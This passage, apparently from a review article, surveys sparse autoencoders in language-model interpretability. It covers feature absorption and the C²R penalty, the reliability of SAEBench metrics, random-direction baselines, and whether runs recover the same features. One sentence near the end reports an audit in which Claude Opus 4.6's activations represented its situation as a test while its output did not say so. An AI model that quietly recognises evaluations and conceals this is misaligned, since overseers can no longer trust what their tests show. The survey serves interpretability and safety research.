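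These changes remove shrinkage but not absorption. Absorption reduces the number of active units on "short" from two to one, which leaves room for another feature among the k active units. Jin and colleagues measured how often a unit for a first letter fails to respond because a more specific unit responds instead. This absorption rate was 0.27 with TopK and 0.20 with BatchTopK.

### Penalties that look across tokens

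L1 and TopK apply to each token separately, and on any one token the absorbed code is sparser. Jin and colleagues therefore add a penalty that compares units over a batch. For each unit, they find the other unit with the most similar decoder column and take the L2 norm of each of the two units' activities over the batch. They add the two norms and multiply the sum by the squared cosine between the columns, or by zero if the cosine is negative.

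In a batch of 100 tokens from the example, five are "short" and 20 others start with S. The separated code has norms of √25 and √5, which add up to 7.24. Full absorption gives √20 and √10, or 7.63, so the sum of norms favours separation over full absorption. But the sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the specific unit absorbs one third of the general feature, so the norms alone would reduce absorption without eliminating it. The cosine factor removes the remaining absorption because it is zero for the separated code. However, it can also make the penalty discourage the correct code if two distinct features have overlapping patterns, a risk that Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

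They trained SAEs with 65,536 units on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens and an average of 100 active units per token. The table shows means over five runs with 95% confidence intervals. The reconstruction score is 1 if replacing the activations leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it does as much damage as deleting them.

| Method | Absorption rate | Units per split concept | Reconstruction score |
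|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK, penalty on decoder cosines only (OrtSAE) | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.960 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without worsening reconstruction. Its advantage over OrtSAE is within the margin of error, and so are the differences in splitting. The Matryoshka SAE, in which each of several nested subsets of units must reconstruct the input on its own, had the least absorption. Jin and colleagues say that this method worsens reconstruction, but here the difference was only 0.003. In single runs on Llama-3-8B, C²R reduced absorption from 0.15 to 0.04. On Qwen3-8B, there was hardly any absorption to reduce.

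### Judging separation without a list of features

SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite, collects several indirect tests. One of them, sparse probing, uses texts labelled for a concept, such as the author's profession or the language. It picks the few units whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a classifier on those units alone. High accuracy with one unit shows that the unit tracks the concept, but the unit could also track other concepts, so the test is better evidence of compactness than of modularity.

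RAVEL tests whether changing one attribute leaves others unchanged. Given a sentence about Paris, it replaces the activations of some SAE units for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to select the units. The model should then continue as if Paris were in Japan, but still give French as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages how often the target attribute changes correctly and how often the others stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, because it never changes the target attribute but preserves all the others.

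In automated interpretation, a language model describes a unit from texts that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Two other tests delete units. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are male, and checks whether deleting the units for gender removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether deleting the units for one class damages the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.

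*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited these tests, partly by using artificial activations with 16,384 planted features. About two thirds of these features form hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its general one, the situation that produces absorption. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on these activations and compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with how closely their decoder columns matched the planted directions.

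SCR and TPP did badly. With ten units deleted, the rank correlation between TPP and the true match was −0.03. For SCR it was 0.65 with ten units deleted but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score lower. An ideal SAE built from the planted directions got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training with 500 units deleted. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics. These results also weaken the evidence from the SCR and TPP improvements that Jin and colleagues report for C²R.

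Sparse probing was more reliable, with a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the true match for features and combinations that the SAEs had room to represent. However, it didn't separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 units, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their average cosine with the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable test overall.

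RAVEL scores varied by only 0.2% when Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE. But RAVEL needs a real language model to edit, so researchers cannot use planted features to check whether it measures true separation. Small differences between SAEs are also hard to detect. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures detected differences between the variants that exceeded random variation. Four of those seven measured reconstruction.

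### Comparisons with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether high scores require learned features. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and required each decoder column to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

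A minimum cosine of 0.8 still lets a column turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was originally at right angles to it, so the constrained SAEs could still learn a good deal. With decoder columns fixed at their random values, RAVEL scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and the gain over that baseline was less than half that of the trained SAEs. For JumpReLU SAEs, explained variance, the share of the activations' variance captured by the reconstruction, dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. The sparse probing results are more worrying, because fixed random columns matched the trained SAE's accuracy of 0.70 in one comparison. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of units, some will track a given concept by chance.

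They also planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 units. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common features. The explained variance was 71%.

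This shows that good reconstruction does not imply the right features. It is weaker evidence of how often SAEs fail on language models. The artificial data were more crowded than the codes in the Gemma experiments, with one active feature for every five dimensions compared with at most one active unit for every seven, though the number of features really active in Gemma is unknown. But the artificial features were independent, which should have made them easier to separate. None of the four SAEs used an L1 penalty. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

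### Tests with known concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025) more closely resembled the experiments with known factors. It generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar that set the voice, tense, sentiment and subject area of each. It then trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and scored them with DCI.

Disentanglement was high, so most units mattered for only one concept. Completeness was low, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten units. The codes were therefore close to modular but far from compact, which fits feature splitting. The high disentanglement may partly reflect the width of the codes, because Joshi and colleagues found with random mixtures that width alone can raise DCI disentanglement. The raw activations scored lower, but they also have far fewer dimensions.

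The study next set the best unit for each concept to five times its maximum activity and measured how much the model's later representation of every concept changed. Selectivity was the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in all the others. When the concepts were nearly uncorrelated, it averaged 0.25 for ReLU SAEs on Gemma and 0.84 for TopK on Pythia. Since the sum covers seven to nine other concept values, a selectivity of 0.25 means that each of them changed about half as much as the intended concept, on average. Side effects may be smaller in normal use, where units are not pushed so far above their maximum activity.

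Changing two units at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects come from individual units, not from interactions between them. Each unit changes several concepts, even if only one concept activates it. Conversely, in tests with exact ground truth, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found units that never respond to a feature but can steer it with high specificity. Scores based on a unit's activity cannot detect either problem.

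Supervised methods usually work better than SAEs when the concept is known in advance. In the December 2025 study, linear classifiers trained on the labels tracked the concepts much more closely than SAE units did, unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated. Chanin cites similar results from Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers built on SAE units did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even with scarce or mislabelled data, and from Wu and colleagues, who found that SAEs steered a model less well than prompting did. These comparisons leave open whether SAEs are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label.

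### Whether two runs find the same features

If two SAEs trained on the same activations find different features, at least one of them has not found the model's own features. Chanin reports that when Paulo and Belrose retrained an SAE with a new seed, only about 30% of the features recurred.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* attributes part of this instability to nonnegativity. Trained SAEs often contain two units with opposite decoder columns, d and −d. These units may encode the positive and negative parts of one signed quantity, or they may encode two features that the model stores in opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example above. Reconstruction error does not distinguish the two cases.

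Allowing negative activations lets one unit represent two opposite directions. On Pythia-160M, this raised the average cosine similarity between matched decoder columns from two training runs from 0.81 to 0.87. The overlap between the runs' sets of active units rose from 0.40 to 0.63, where 1 means identical sets. A more powerful encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but reduced the overlap to 0.38. The paper also proves that two SAEs can share a decoder and reconstruct equally well while activating different units.

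The paper's theorem on agreement between runs requires that, for every unit, two inputs can share that unit and no other. Separate units for "short" and "starts with S" violate this, because any two inputs that share the "short" unit also share the "starts with S" unit. The absorbed code can satisfy the requirement. Runs can therefore agree on an absorbed code, and the theorem may even guarantee that they do, while its condition excludes the separated code.

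### How laboratories regarded SAEs in late 2026

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from the goal that made SAEs prominent, which was to break a model down completely into understandable parts. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly (Nanda, Engels et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes Anthropic's shift mainly to the growing need to monitor current models and investigate their misbehaviour.

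Neither team's change of direction shows that SAEs don't work. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a competing method that replaces the sparse code with text. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and another reconstructs the vector from the description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training objective does not require the descriptions to be faithful, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

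*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, raises a more fundamental challenge. It argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, the image network that helped to popularise the idea. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Cammarata presents this alternative explanation as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a companion post from Goodfire studied language models that send each token through only part of the network, and reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by just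 2.9%.

*Complete or Sparse* concludes that when features are sparse and nonnegative and a network has enough neurons for them, the efficient code gives each feature its own neuron. Such a network would not need an SAE to separate its features. It is not settled whether large language models are in this position. Neurons that are easy to describe are not enough to show it, because the near-random units of Korznikov and colleagues were also easy to describe.
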